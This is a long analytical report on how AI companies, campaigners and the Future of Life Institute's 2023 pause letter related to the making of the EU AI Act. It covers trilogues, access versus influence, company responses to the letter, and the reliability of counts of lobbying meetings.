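# Lobbying and coordination by AI companies on the 2023 pause letter and EU AI regulation

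## Background: how the AI Act was made and how lobbying is judged

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their strongest systems for six months. By then the European Union had been negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, for almost two years. AI companies, other businesses and campaign groups tried to influence both debates. These efforts are lobbying in the broad sense of any attempt to affect a public decision, whether through meetings with officials, position papers, public campaigns or funded research.

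The companies clearly lobbied, but it is much harder to establish whether they changed anything, partly because of how the EU writes its laws and partly because people use the word "influence" to mean several different things.

### Who makes an EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. It then goes to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit. Each may amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if both agree on the same text, as the Council explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*. In Parliament, a committee does most of the work. One MEP, the rapporteur, leads work on the proposal, and "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups follow it. The AI Act had two lead MEPs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles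 technical points, and the member states' ambassadors to the EU handle politically sensitive ones.

Parliament and the Council mostly negotiate a common text in private. They do this in trilogues, which are closed meetings of negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission that the EU treaties do not mention. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, traces the practice to the early 1990s and counts 973 such meetings in the parliamentary term from 2019 to 2024. The negotiators work from a four-column document, with a column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise wording reached so far. Staff settle much of the detail in technical meetings and leave the rest to the politicians. Parliament and the Council must still formally approve the result, but they seldom make substantive amendments at that stage because doing so would reopen the deal, so in practice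 the text is settled in the trilogue.

In a trilogue, the Commission is officially meant to help Parliament and the Council agree. Del Monte cites an expert who argued in 2020 that it tends to defend its own draft instead. Lobbyists on the AI Act seem to have thought so too. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, found in *Byte by byte* that meetings with the Commission on AI peaked in June and July 2023, immediately after Parliament had settled its position.

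The people a lobbyist needs to reach change as a law advances. Before there is a proposal, lobbyists try to reach the Commission officials drafting it through public consultations, expert groups or private meetings. Once the proposal is out, they turn to the rapporteurs, the other MEPs who can table amendments, and the ministries and Brussels missions of 27 governments. During the trilogue, only the negotiating teams and the governments behind them can still change the text. Lobbying continues after adoption because officials still have to write guidance and the EU can amend the law, as it did with the AI Act in 2026.

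### The timeline, 2021 to 2026

The AI Act took three years and one month to go from proposal to final adoption, according to the dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Parliament voted in June 2023 (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including quality of service requirements*), March 2024 (JURIST, *EU officially approves world's first landmark AI legislation*, 2024) and June 2026 (datenrecht.ch, *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, 2026).

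| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, and trilogues follow |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement |
| March and May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, adopts the law |
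| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance for providers of general-purpose AI |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament, then the Council, adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delays parts of the Act |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules start to apply |

The pause letter was published after the Council had adopted its position on the AI Act and before Parliament adopted its own. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before the Council settled its text, so only Parliament took its position after the public had been using chatbots for months.

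### Who should carry the duties

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and put almost no duties on most other software. General-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, fit this scheme badly because they have many possible uses and no particular one until someone applies them.

A laboratory might train a general language model, which a software firm then uses to build a product that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain might buy that product. The Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. If the ranking marks down women who have taken career breaks, the software firm can test for this fault because it chose the use and knows the setting. But it did not choose the model's training text, and it may have no way to inspect or retrain the model. The laboratory could check the model for such biases once, for all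 its customers, but it does not know whether a given customer will use it to rank applicants or draft birthday cards.

The large model builders wanted the law to focus on how AI was used. According to Commission minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft asked in March 2023 for rules focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT. Some MEPs had a related worry. When the two rapporteurs suggested in early 2023 that systems able to write complex texts without human oversight should count as high-risk, the centre-right MEP Axel Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities.

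Corporate Europe Observatory replies that a law covering only uses would leave the development of the underlying models almost unregulated, while the firms that apply them would bear the cost of complying. It also cites research on "foundation models", a Stanford term that Parliament later adopted for large models on which others build. That research lists biases in the model itself among the dangers. Such biases can reappear in every product built on the model, and rules aimed at a hiring-tool firm will not make the laboratory that built the model look for them.

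The builders' argument served their own interest, but that does not make it wrong. Risk does depend heavily on use. The argument is weakest where the firm applying the model lacks the information to comply. A law can divide the work in such cases, requiring the builder to test and document the model and the downstream firm to assess its own use of the model. Much of the bargaining in 2022 and 2023 was over how to divide that work. The Council extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the hard details for the Commission to settle later, and Parliament wrote separate duties for foundation models.

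### Access, preference attainment and influence

Access is contact with decision-makers, such as a meeting with a commissioner. Preference attainment is how close the final decision comes to what a group asked for, whatever the cause. Influence is a change in the decision that would not have happened without the lobbying. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, also treats influence as causal.

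An invented case shows how much these can differ. A draft law requires an outside audit of hiring tools every year. Negotiators learn from their own civil servants that the country has too few auditors and are ready to drop the requirement. In the end they keep it but require an audit only every second year.

- A software trade association had twenty meetings with the negotiators and asked for no audits at all. Its arguments moved nobody. It had access and nothing else.
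- A small federation of recruiters had put a paper on its website asking for an audit every second year. No official read it. The federation attained its preference in full, by luck.
- A trade union wanted hiring tools banned. It met no official, but its newspaper campaign made dropping the audit too embarrassing. The law is still far from what the union asked for, yet without the union there would be no audit. It had influence.

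Someone counting meetings would conclude that the trade association was the powerful party, while someone comparing requests with the final text would conclude that the recruiters were. To find the union's part, they would have to reconstruct why the negotiators changed their minds.

That reconstruction is called process tracing, which means following one decision step by step and testing rival explanations of it. Dür thinks it tends to underestimate influence, because researchers may mistake unrecorded private conversations for an absence of lobbying. It also relies on interviews, in which lobbyists may exaggerate their effect and officials may play it down. Comparing requests with outcomes tends to overestimate influence, because it can credit a group with results that public opinion or a stronger ally produced. But it can detect influence that involves no visible lobbying, for example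 when officials soften a rule because they fear that firms will invest elsewhere. A stated request may also be a bargaining position, and a company that asks for more than it expects will look less successful than it considers itself. Another method, asking participants or experts who was influential, is simple but measures reputation. Dür recommends combining methods, and adds that a group's silence late in the process proves little, because it may have got what it wanted before the Commission published its proposal.

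Corporate Europe Observatory reports a surge of industry meetings with MEPs in March 2023, notes that Parliament then retreated from treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk, and concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked. The meetings show that the industry had access, and the retreat brought the text closer to what the companies wanted. But Voss and others had their own objections, so the sequence alone doesn't show whether Parliament would have kept its position without the lobbying.

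*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) found that business did worse overall than citizen groups. It compared the positions of 1,043 groups, companies and other non-state actors with the outcome on 112 contested issues in 70 Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010. Business did better where an issue stirred little conflict or where Parliament had a smaller role, but neither condition held for the AI Act. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall acknowledge that some of the success they measured may be luck. They judged success by whether each law left a group better or worse off than no new law would have, so almost any regulation counts as a loss for a firm that prefers none. The same law can look like a corporate victory when compared with the strictest draft considered. Their data also start at the Commission's proposal, so they leave out whatever business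 had already kept off the agenda.

### What the public can see

Access is the only one of the three that is routinely recorded in public, mainly in the Transparency Register, an online database of organisations that lobby the EU. Parliament, the Council and the Commission set the register's current rules in the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*. The rules count position papers, open letters and commissioned research as lobbying, as well as meetings. They exempt legal advice, answers to an institution's direct request for data or expertise, chance or private encounters, and all lobbying by governments, including foreign ones. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing press reports, says the United States sent European policymakers suggested edits to the AI Act in August 2023, which the rules did not require anyone to register.

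The spending figures are rough. Companies estimate their own yearly lobbying costs and pick a bracket, from under €10,000 to €10 million or more. The estimate covers all their EU lobbying, so it does not show how much they spent on the AI Act. Organisations without commercial interests must instead give their budget and name large donors, but the European Court of Auditors, which examined the register for 2019 to 2022, found that they could avoid this by declaring that they represented only themselves or their members. About a third of the registered NGOs and similar bodies (1,207 of 3,529) had done so and did not disclose their funding. The main penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the register, but over those four years the register's staff removed only six lobbyists after complaints and investigations.

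How much of a meeting the public could see in 2023 depended on whom the lobbyist met.

| Person met | EU-level record of meetings in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Commissioners, their personal staff, directors-general | Had to publish them |
| Other Commission staff | No duty to publish |
| Rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs, committee chairs | Had to publish scheduled meetings |
| Other MEPs and their assistants | No duty until 1 November 2023, then as for rapporteurs |
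| Member states' ambassadors and their deputies | Published only by states holding the Council presidency or due to take it next |
| National ministries | None |

The auditors note that none of the institutions counts emails or unscheduled phone calls as meetings. For the AI Act, the most serious gap is on the Council's side. Spain held the presidency and Belgium was next during the trilogues in the second half of 2023, so the commitment did not cover the ambassadors of France, Germany or Italy. Most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings until weeks before the final deal. The Commission's rules are now tighter. Since January 2025, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) has required every manager down to head of unit to meet only registered lobbyists and to publish each meeting, with minutes, within two weeks. Bion, in *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules*,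 reports that 400 officials previously had such a duty and quotes an MEP's estimate that the change added 1,100.

Researchers depend on freedom-of-information requests to learn what was discussed at older meetings. EU law makes legislative documents public in principle, with exceptions that the EU's courts have read narrowly. In 2018, in a case about four-column documents, they held that Parliament could not refuse access to trilogue papers without showing a specific and foreseeable harm. But Del Monte reports that an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found the Council and the Commission still applying the exceptions too broadly. Delay matters as much as refusal, because a document released after the vote comes too late to inform it. Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth has filed complaint against European Commission* (2025) reports that in February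 2025 the environmental law group lodged a complaint over another Commission decision, adopted on the same day as the new meeting rules. ClientEarth said the decision kept the public from documents on ongoing files.

Document requests also cover only some of the people involved. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that individual MEPs do not have to answer them, so little is on record about what lobbyists told most of Parliament. National governments follow their own laws, and some are more open than the EU institutions. The Swedish government, for example, released position papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states during the trilogues.

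## How companies and campaigners responded to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute addressed its letter to AI companies. Those that responded mostly did so in interviews and at conferences. These remarks are good evidence of the position executives wanted the public to hear, but weaker evidence of their motives, and they don't show what executives said to officials in private. The systems the companies went on to train are better evidence of how they took the letter, although outsiders could see only part of that work.

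### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, about a week earlier. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

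During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories wanted rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw products already on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the target as "a very small pool of actors". The signatories also asked policymakers for measures including dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm that AI causes. The letter does not mention the AI Act.

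The pause letter based part of its case on a statement OpenAI had published a month earlier. OpenAI wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The signatories agreed and said that point had come.

The letter did not define its central term, a model's "power". Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter gave no way to measure power or verify a pause. The organisers later suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so a rival could not have known for certain whether its next model would exceed the threshold. These gaps made the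 request easy to criticise on technical grounds and made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company was complying.

### Who signed, and why

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several non-profits and with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. They included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, the heads of two smaller AI companies, also signed.

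The leaders of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta did not sign the letter, but a few Microsoft engineers did. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* lists engineers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the signatories.

The number of signatures is only a rough measure of support for the letter. The institute's page shows 31,810, while other counts range from nearly 34,000 to more than 50,000. Someone shared the text on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. The institute says it then improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list are genuine.

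In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) tried to find out what the early signatories had meant by signing. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, who came from five continents and ranged from retired academics to company heads.

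Almost none of the signatories the students interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it. They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted somebody to take notice. Some wanted to reach developers, and others wanted to reach governments. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," the robot ethicist Alan Winfield told the students.

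For many of these people, then, the letter was a way to lobby governments and the public, even though it was addressed to AI labs. Signatories who wanted regulation could consider the letter a success even if no company paused training.

The study was coursework without peer review, about a quarter of the people contacted contributed, and Struckman and Kupiec describe the sample as very small and biased. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May 2023, when it was already clear that the large companies would not stop, so respondents had good reason to remember that they had not expected a pause. Hindsight is less likely to have affected the finding about motives, since the respondents' worries about misinformation, jobs and concentrated power did not depend on what the companies had done.

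### What the companies said

The day after the letter became news, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded. Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers, told Kahn that it was helpful for people to debate different ways of making AI safer and referred to an earlier blog post, but it neither accepted nor rejected the request for a pause.

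Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, discussed the letter in a podcast released on 31 March. *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that an interviewer asked Pichai why he could not email his engineers and tell them to stop. Pichai asked what that would achieve if others carried on, and said there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". He favoured regulation and liked the spirit of the letter, but did not endorse a moratorium.

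The organisers largely shared this diagnosis. They wrote in their FAQs that they believed the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The letter therefore called for every key actor to pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. In the interview, Pichai neither offered to stop if other companies did nor backed a government moratorium, though a company worried only about its rivals could have done either. His argument explains why Google would not stop alone, but it leaves open whether Google would have wanted a pause that bound everyone.

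Microsoft's leaders were more openly opposed. Its president, Brad Smith, told a conference on 12 April, "I don't see people pausing the research", according to Capelouto (2023), in *Microsoft president*. Smith thought a pause would achieve nothing if regulation paused as well, and wanted governments to speed up instead. The signatories had also asked governments to speed up regulation during the six months. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, told Mathews (2023), in *Microsoft’s chief scientific officer, one of the world’s leading A.I. experts*, that he respected the signatories but found the request "very ill-defined". Horvitz doubted that a pause was feasible and preferred more, and perhaps even faster, research.

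In the same interview, Horvitz said that governments should regulate particular uses of AI through the agencies that already oversee each sector. This matched Microsoft's position on the AI Act. A pause on training would have restricted the technology before anyone had applied it, and Microsoft was asking the EU to avoid that kind of rule.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the letter at an MIT event on 13 April. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. He said the company was not doing so and would not "for some time", and Gizmodo quotes him calling the letter "sort of silly" for that reason. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he also said that the letter left out the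 safety issues raised by other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

Altman had a point, because a limit on training larger models would not address the risks of connecting an existing model to other software or giving it new tools. But this gap is a reason to ask for more safeguards and doesn't show that the proposed one was useless. OpenAI had itself suggested something similar in the passage that the signatories quoted.

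Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and its best-known voice in the debate, said on Twitter that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise. His argument was about the science and the right to do research, and he did not present it as company policy.

Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It contained no request for any company to stop doing anything.

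### What the companies did

Euronews (2023) concluded in September that "it's fair to say the major players did not press the pause button," citing the release of Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. These releases show that the companies kept competing, but they are poor evidence that anyone went against the letter's request, because both models were generally weaker than GPT-4 and the proposed pause covered only stronger ones.

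Google was more clearly training a model meant to compete with GPT-4 during the six-month pause the letter proposed. On 10 May 2023, seven weeks after the date on the letter, it announced that it was training a new model called Gemini. In December it reported that the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on most of the tests it had run.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to classify. If Altman's statement was accurate, which outsiders could not verify, the company was not training GPT-5 in the weeks after the letter and had no immediate plans to start. It released several improved models before announcing one called GPT-5 in August 2025. For at least part of the six months, the institute may have got roughly what it wanted from the company it was most worried about. But Altman presented this as OpenAI's existing plan and cited it as evidence that the letter was mistaken. In the terms used earlier,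 this would be preference attainment without influence.

Musk publicly called for a halt to the most advanced training while setting up a company that would need to do it. He incorporated xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023 and announced it publicly in July. The institute had collected early signatures for weeks before publishing the letter, so Musk may have signed shortly before or shortly after the incorporation. OpenAI's lawyer raised the letter when cross-examining Musk in 2026, according to Robertson's (2026) live blog of the trial over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. OpenAI had a reason to raise it, since the company was arguing that Musk's lawsuit was meant to hold OpenAI back and help xAI (Fortune, 2026).

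A pause at GPT-4's level would have done little harm to a company with no model, and might have given it time to catch up. Musk therefore had a possible commercial motive, but this does not prove he acted on it, and he had warned about advanced AI for years. According to Fortune (2023), Musk said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record.

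The companies may also have argued against the letter in private. Aguirre, then the institute's executive director, accuses large technology companies in *The Pause Letter* (2024) of "aggressively lobbying against regulation", but gives no example of a company lobbying officials against the pause. Companies had little reason to do so, because no major government had proposed a moratorium. The AI Act was a far more pressing target because it was already before legislators. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic even endorsed a petition for the US government to find a way to slow AI development if it became too rapid, as GigaLaw's *OpenAI, Anthropic Ask U.S. Government to 'Deliberately Pace' AI Development* reports.

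### The researchers who objected

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote opens with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the risks of ever-larger language models. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that those risks had never been about AI being "too powerful". Kahn quoted her as saying they were about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment. Reuters found four experts cited in the letter who had concerns about it.

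Bender also thought that the letter, though presented as a warning about the dangers of AI, fed the hype about it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agreed, and suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. He was more worried about existing models making serious mistakes as developers connected them to the internet.

The organisers replied to both complaints in their FAQs. On present harms, they said that discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power were serious problems, that they had supported measures against them, including the AI Act, and that people could work on both kinds of risk at once. On hype, they said that no known barrier ruled out AI competitive with humans at almost any task, but conceded that they might be wrong about how soon it would arrive. Progress since 2023 has supported their view of the timing.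 But their reply does not fully answer Bender, who objected that the danger comes from the people and companies that control these systems, while the letter dwells on "digital minds" that nobody can reliably control.

Many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried most about the same present-day harms as the letter's critics. These signatories and the critics disagreed about whether to sign a letter that emphasized other concerns.

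Andrew Ng, a deep-learning pioneer who runs an AI company, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because advanced AI was already helping people in education, health care and food. He thought that only governments could enforce a pause, and that having them halt technologies they did not understand would be anti-competitive and set a bad precedent. In April, Ng and LeCun argued against the pause in a public discussion, where LeCun said that governments should regulate products, not research. Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, argued in *High Anx-AI-ety*, a review of 2023, that some limits on AI would burden open-source developers and so help established companies.

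The organisers could answer the worry about lost benefits by saying that existing systems would stay in use and that research on improving them would continue. They had more trouble defending the length of the pause. They said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but admitted that the governance measures they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause would therefore have done little to set back the leading companies, and it would have ended before the work that was supposed to justify it was complete. Horvitz made a similar point when he said that six months "doesn't really mean very much". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, said that the letter should instead have called for an indefinite halt.

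The organisers' best answer was that the pause could build political will for slower measures. They compared it with the recombinant DNA research of the 1970s, when scientists halted certain experiments and then agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. The comparison shows that researchers can sometimes stop voluntarily. It helps less with the problem Pichai raised, because the AI laboratories were companies competing for customers, with billions of dollars at stake.

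### Did the letter change the AI Act?

The organisers' later accounts of the letter focus mainly on the attention it attracted. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. In the FAQs published nine days after the date on the letter, however, the "central hope" was that the competing companies would pause and coordinate. The two statements are compatible, since one can hope for something without expecting it, but after the pause failed to happen the emphasis shifted to a goal that was much easier to declare achieved.

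By that later standard, the letter did well. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, told Euronews that the organisers had not expected such a response. The institute said UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, used the letter to urge governments to move faster on its AI ethics principles. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

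The organisers made their boldest suggestion about Europe in the same press release, writing that since the letter "the EU strengthened its draft AI law". Readers would naturally take this as a claim of influence, even though it literally means only that the change came after the letter, because it heads a list of developments in a text about what the letter had set in motion.

The European Parliament was working on how to regulate general-purpose AI before the pause letter existed. In February 2023 its rapporteurs suggested that ChatGPT-like systems should count as high-risk, and in mid-March they circulated draft duties for the makers of general-purpose AI, so the letter cannot have caused either step. Parliament adopted its position, with the new duties for foundation models, twelve weeks after the date on the letter.

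ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, can explain both. The Council's negotiators had already spent months on general-purpose systems by then, but the chatbot made an existing gap in the law much more visible.

Whether the draft became stronger after March is also debatable. Parliament's June text was tougher than the Commission's 2021 proposal, but arguably softer than what the rapporteurs had suggested in February.

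The best evidence that the pause letter had some effect is an open letter that a dozen MEPs working on the AI Act, including both rapporteurs, published in reply on 17 April 2023. They distanced themselves from the Future of Life Institute's more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules in the AI Act designed for foundation models, and asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to convene a world summit on AI.

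This shows that the letter reached the people drafting the law and that they thought it worth answering, but not that they changed the law because of it. The promised rules continued work already under way, and politicians with a bill in progress have an incentive to present it as the answer to a worry in the news. The letter may have sped up the work or made strict duties easier to defend to sceptical colleagues. Establishing either effect would require drafts from before and after 22 March showing a change that ChatGPT and the earlier negotiations do not explain, or a negotiator's account of why a particular provision survived. Even then, the letter's effect would be hard to separate from that of the institute's own lobbying in Brussels.

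## Counting meetings and lobbying budgets

The best-known figures on lobbying over the AI Act come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group. It has an interest in the result, but it explains its method and publishes the underlying data. Its counts are strong evidence that business had most of the recorded access to Parliament and the Commission. They are a less reliable measure of how large the imbalance was, and they don't cover national governments. Declared lobbying budgets are an even rougher measure than the counts.

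### How the group built its counts

The counts for Parliament are based on the meetings that MEPs declare on its website. Parltrack, a project that collects Parliament's public records, scraped the list on 16 January and 12 October 2023. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), Corporate Europe Observatory's report on the early negotiations, used the January copy, which listed 35,287 meetings. The group's *Byte by byte* used the October copy, which listed 51,846.

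The researchers kept an entry if its title or related-business field mentioned artificial intelligence in any language. In January they also kept entries that mentioned AIDA, a temporary committee that wrote a report on AI policy but did not handle the Act. They then looked up each lobbyist and classified it as industry, trade association, civil society, academia and research, or public body. They left the type blank when they could not tell.

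Selecting meetings by title would exclude a discussion of the AI Act that an MEP logged as "digital policy" and include a meeting about AI in farming even if nobody mentioned the law. The figures therefore cover meetings on AI in general, although Corporate Europe Observatory described them in a press release as meetings "on the AI Act". The difference matters most for the January count, which starts in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act.

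Classifying the lobbyists also takes judgement. Schyns grouped think tanks with universities, but some think tanks take money from technology companies. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinationals, treats such groups as part of the companies' lobbying network. One of them, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told SOMO that this was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and that it would have reached the same conclusions without the funding. Counting these think tanks as industry would raise the industry share in the same logs.

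The "industry" category also includes firms other than AI companies. Siemens and Bosch were among the ten lobbyists with the most AI meetings up to January 2023. A manufacturer that builds other firms' models into its products may well want the law to put more duties on the model builder, which is the opposite of what Google and Microsoft wanted.

### Meetings with Parliament and the Commission

The group counted AI meetings held by senior Commission officials. The table shows its results, with percentages rounded to the nearest whole number (the group rounded down, to 66% and 86%).

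| | Parliament, 2019 to January 2023 | Parliament, January to October 2023 | Commission, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged meetings on AI | 1,012 | 277 | 97 |
| With industry and trade associations | 565 (56%) | 185 (67%) | 84 (87%) |
| With civil society | 130 (13%) | about 10% | 12 (12%) |
| With academics and research institutes | 127 (13%) | – | 1 (1%) |

Google had the most meetings with MEPs in the earlier period, with 28. The European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14, and the digital rights groups EDRi and AlgorithmWatch were also in the top ten. A few campaign groups were therefore able to meet MEPs about as often as large companies. Business's advantage came largely from how many businesses lobbied, since most of the 551 lobbyists in the data had only one or a few meetings.

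Business's share of Parliament meetings rose by 11 percentage points in 2023, while civil society's fell by about three. The other eight points or so came from public bodies, researchers and lobbyists whom the group could not classify. The closure of AIDA in 2022 may explain part of this shift, if that committee had attracted more officials and academics than the negotiations on the law did.

March 2023 was the busiest month, with 67 of the year's 277 meetings. The American Chamber of Commerce, which represents US companies, had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Corporate Europe Observatory links this peak to the rapporteurs' proposal that month of duties for general-purpose AI. The link is probably right, but it does not show who was pressing whom, because lobbyists of every kind seek meetings when a committee is drafting, and MEPs also invite them. The pause letter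 probably came too late in the month to explain most of the meetings.

The imbalance was greater at the Commission. In 2023, Google alone had ten meetings about AI with commissioners and their personal staff, while senior officials had twelve with all civil society groups combined.

In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year (84 of 97) had been with business. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the share for 2023 at 78%, without explaining the change. The most likely reason is that the November figure could not include the last weeks of the year. Thirty more meetings, half of them with business, would bring the count to 99 of 127, which is 78%. But the end of the year would then have been far more balanced than the months before it, so the group may instead have reclassified some lobbyists or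 counted different officials.

A press release that Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) issued with two partner groups gives 78% as the share of senior officials who met industry, rather than the share of meetings that were with industry. The wording is probably a mistake. If the article's version is right, business still had more than three quarters of the meetings.

### What the logs leave out

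When Parltrack made its second copy, most MEPs were not yet required to log their meetings, and some who were required to did not. Schyns found that several of those MEPs declared meetings only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. The two shadow rapporteurs from Identity and Democracy, a far-right group, still declared none, and nobody else in their group had logged a meeting on AI.

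Many entries also appeared late. The October copy contains 38,922 meetings from before 2023, at least 3,600 more than the January copy's total. Unless Parltrack improved its collection between the two copies, MEPs were still adding meetings weeks or months after they took place. The 2023 count is probably too low for the same reason, especially for the summer and early autumn.

Assistants did not have to log their meetings. One told Schyns that successful lobbyists "realise that it is more productive to meet with the assistant", because assistants and political advisers do the drafting. If so, the logs omit some of the most important meetings.

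MEPs logged 277 meetings, 185 with industry and 92 with people from outside it. These gaps would bring industry's share down to half only if MEPs had failed to log 93 more non-industry meetings than industry meetings. Even if they logged every industry meeting, they would have had to leave out 93 of 185 non-industry meetings, or just over half.

The published figure may well understate industry's share instead. If MEPs failed to log 91 business meetings and no others, industry's true share was 75%. In the January data, the Greens and the Left accounted for nearly half of all meetings with civil society but only 13% of those with industry. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group accounted for 61% of the industry meetings. If the parties that met with business more often were also less careful about logging meetings, the published share is too low. Identity and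 Democracy logged no meetings, which is one sign that parties differed in how carefully they kept records, but it doesn't show whom the group's members met.

The Commission figure is more reliable. Officials recorded only 13 meetings with groups other than business, and another 71 would have to be missing for business's share to fall to half. Senior officials already had to publish their meetings, but the logs don't cover the less senior staff who do much of the detailed work, so whether their meetings were similarly imbalanced is unknown.

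A count also gives a courtesy call the same weight as a working session on the wording of an article, and minutes are often missing. In February 2024, the European Ombudsman took up a case with the Commission in which the complainant had asked about 20 meetings. The Commission had minutes for only seven of them.

Nobody can make a comparable count for the Council. Schyns cites earlier research by Corporate Europe Observatory that found 13 business lobbies there for every trade union or NGO, but that figure is general and does not count meetings on AI. Research on individual governments suggests that the missing data matter. Corporate Europe Observatory, drawing on work by the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that the German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, between June and November 2023. OpenAI had seven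 logged meetings with MEPs that year. The EU's logs include OpenAI's meetings but not Aleph Alpha's meetings with the German government, which had a vote in the Council and was among the governments that resisted strict rules for foundation models.

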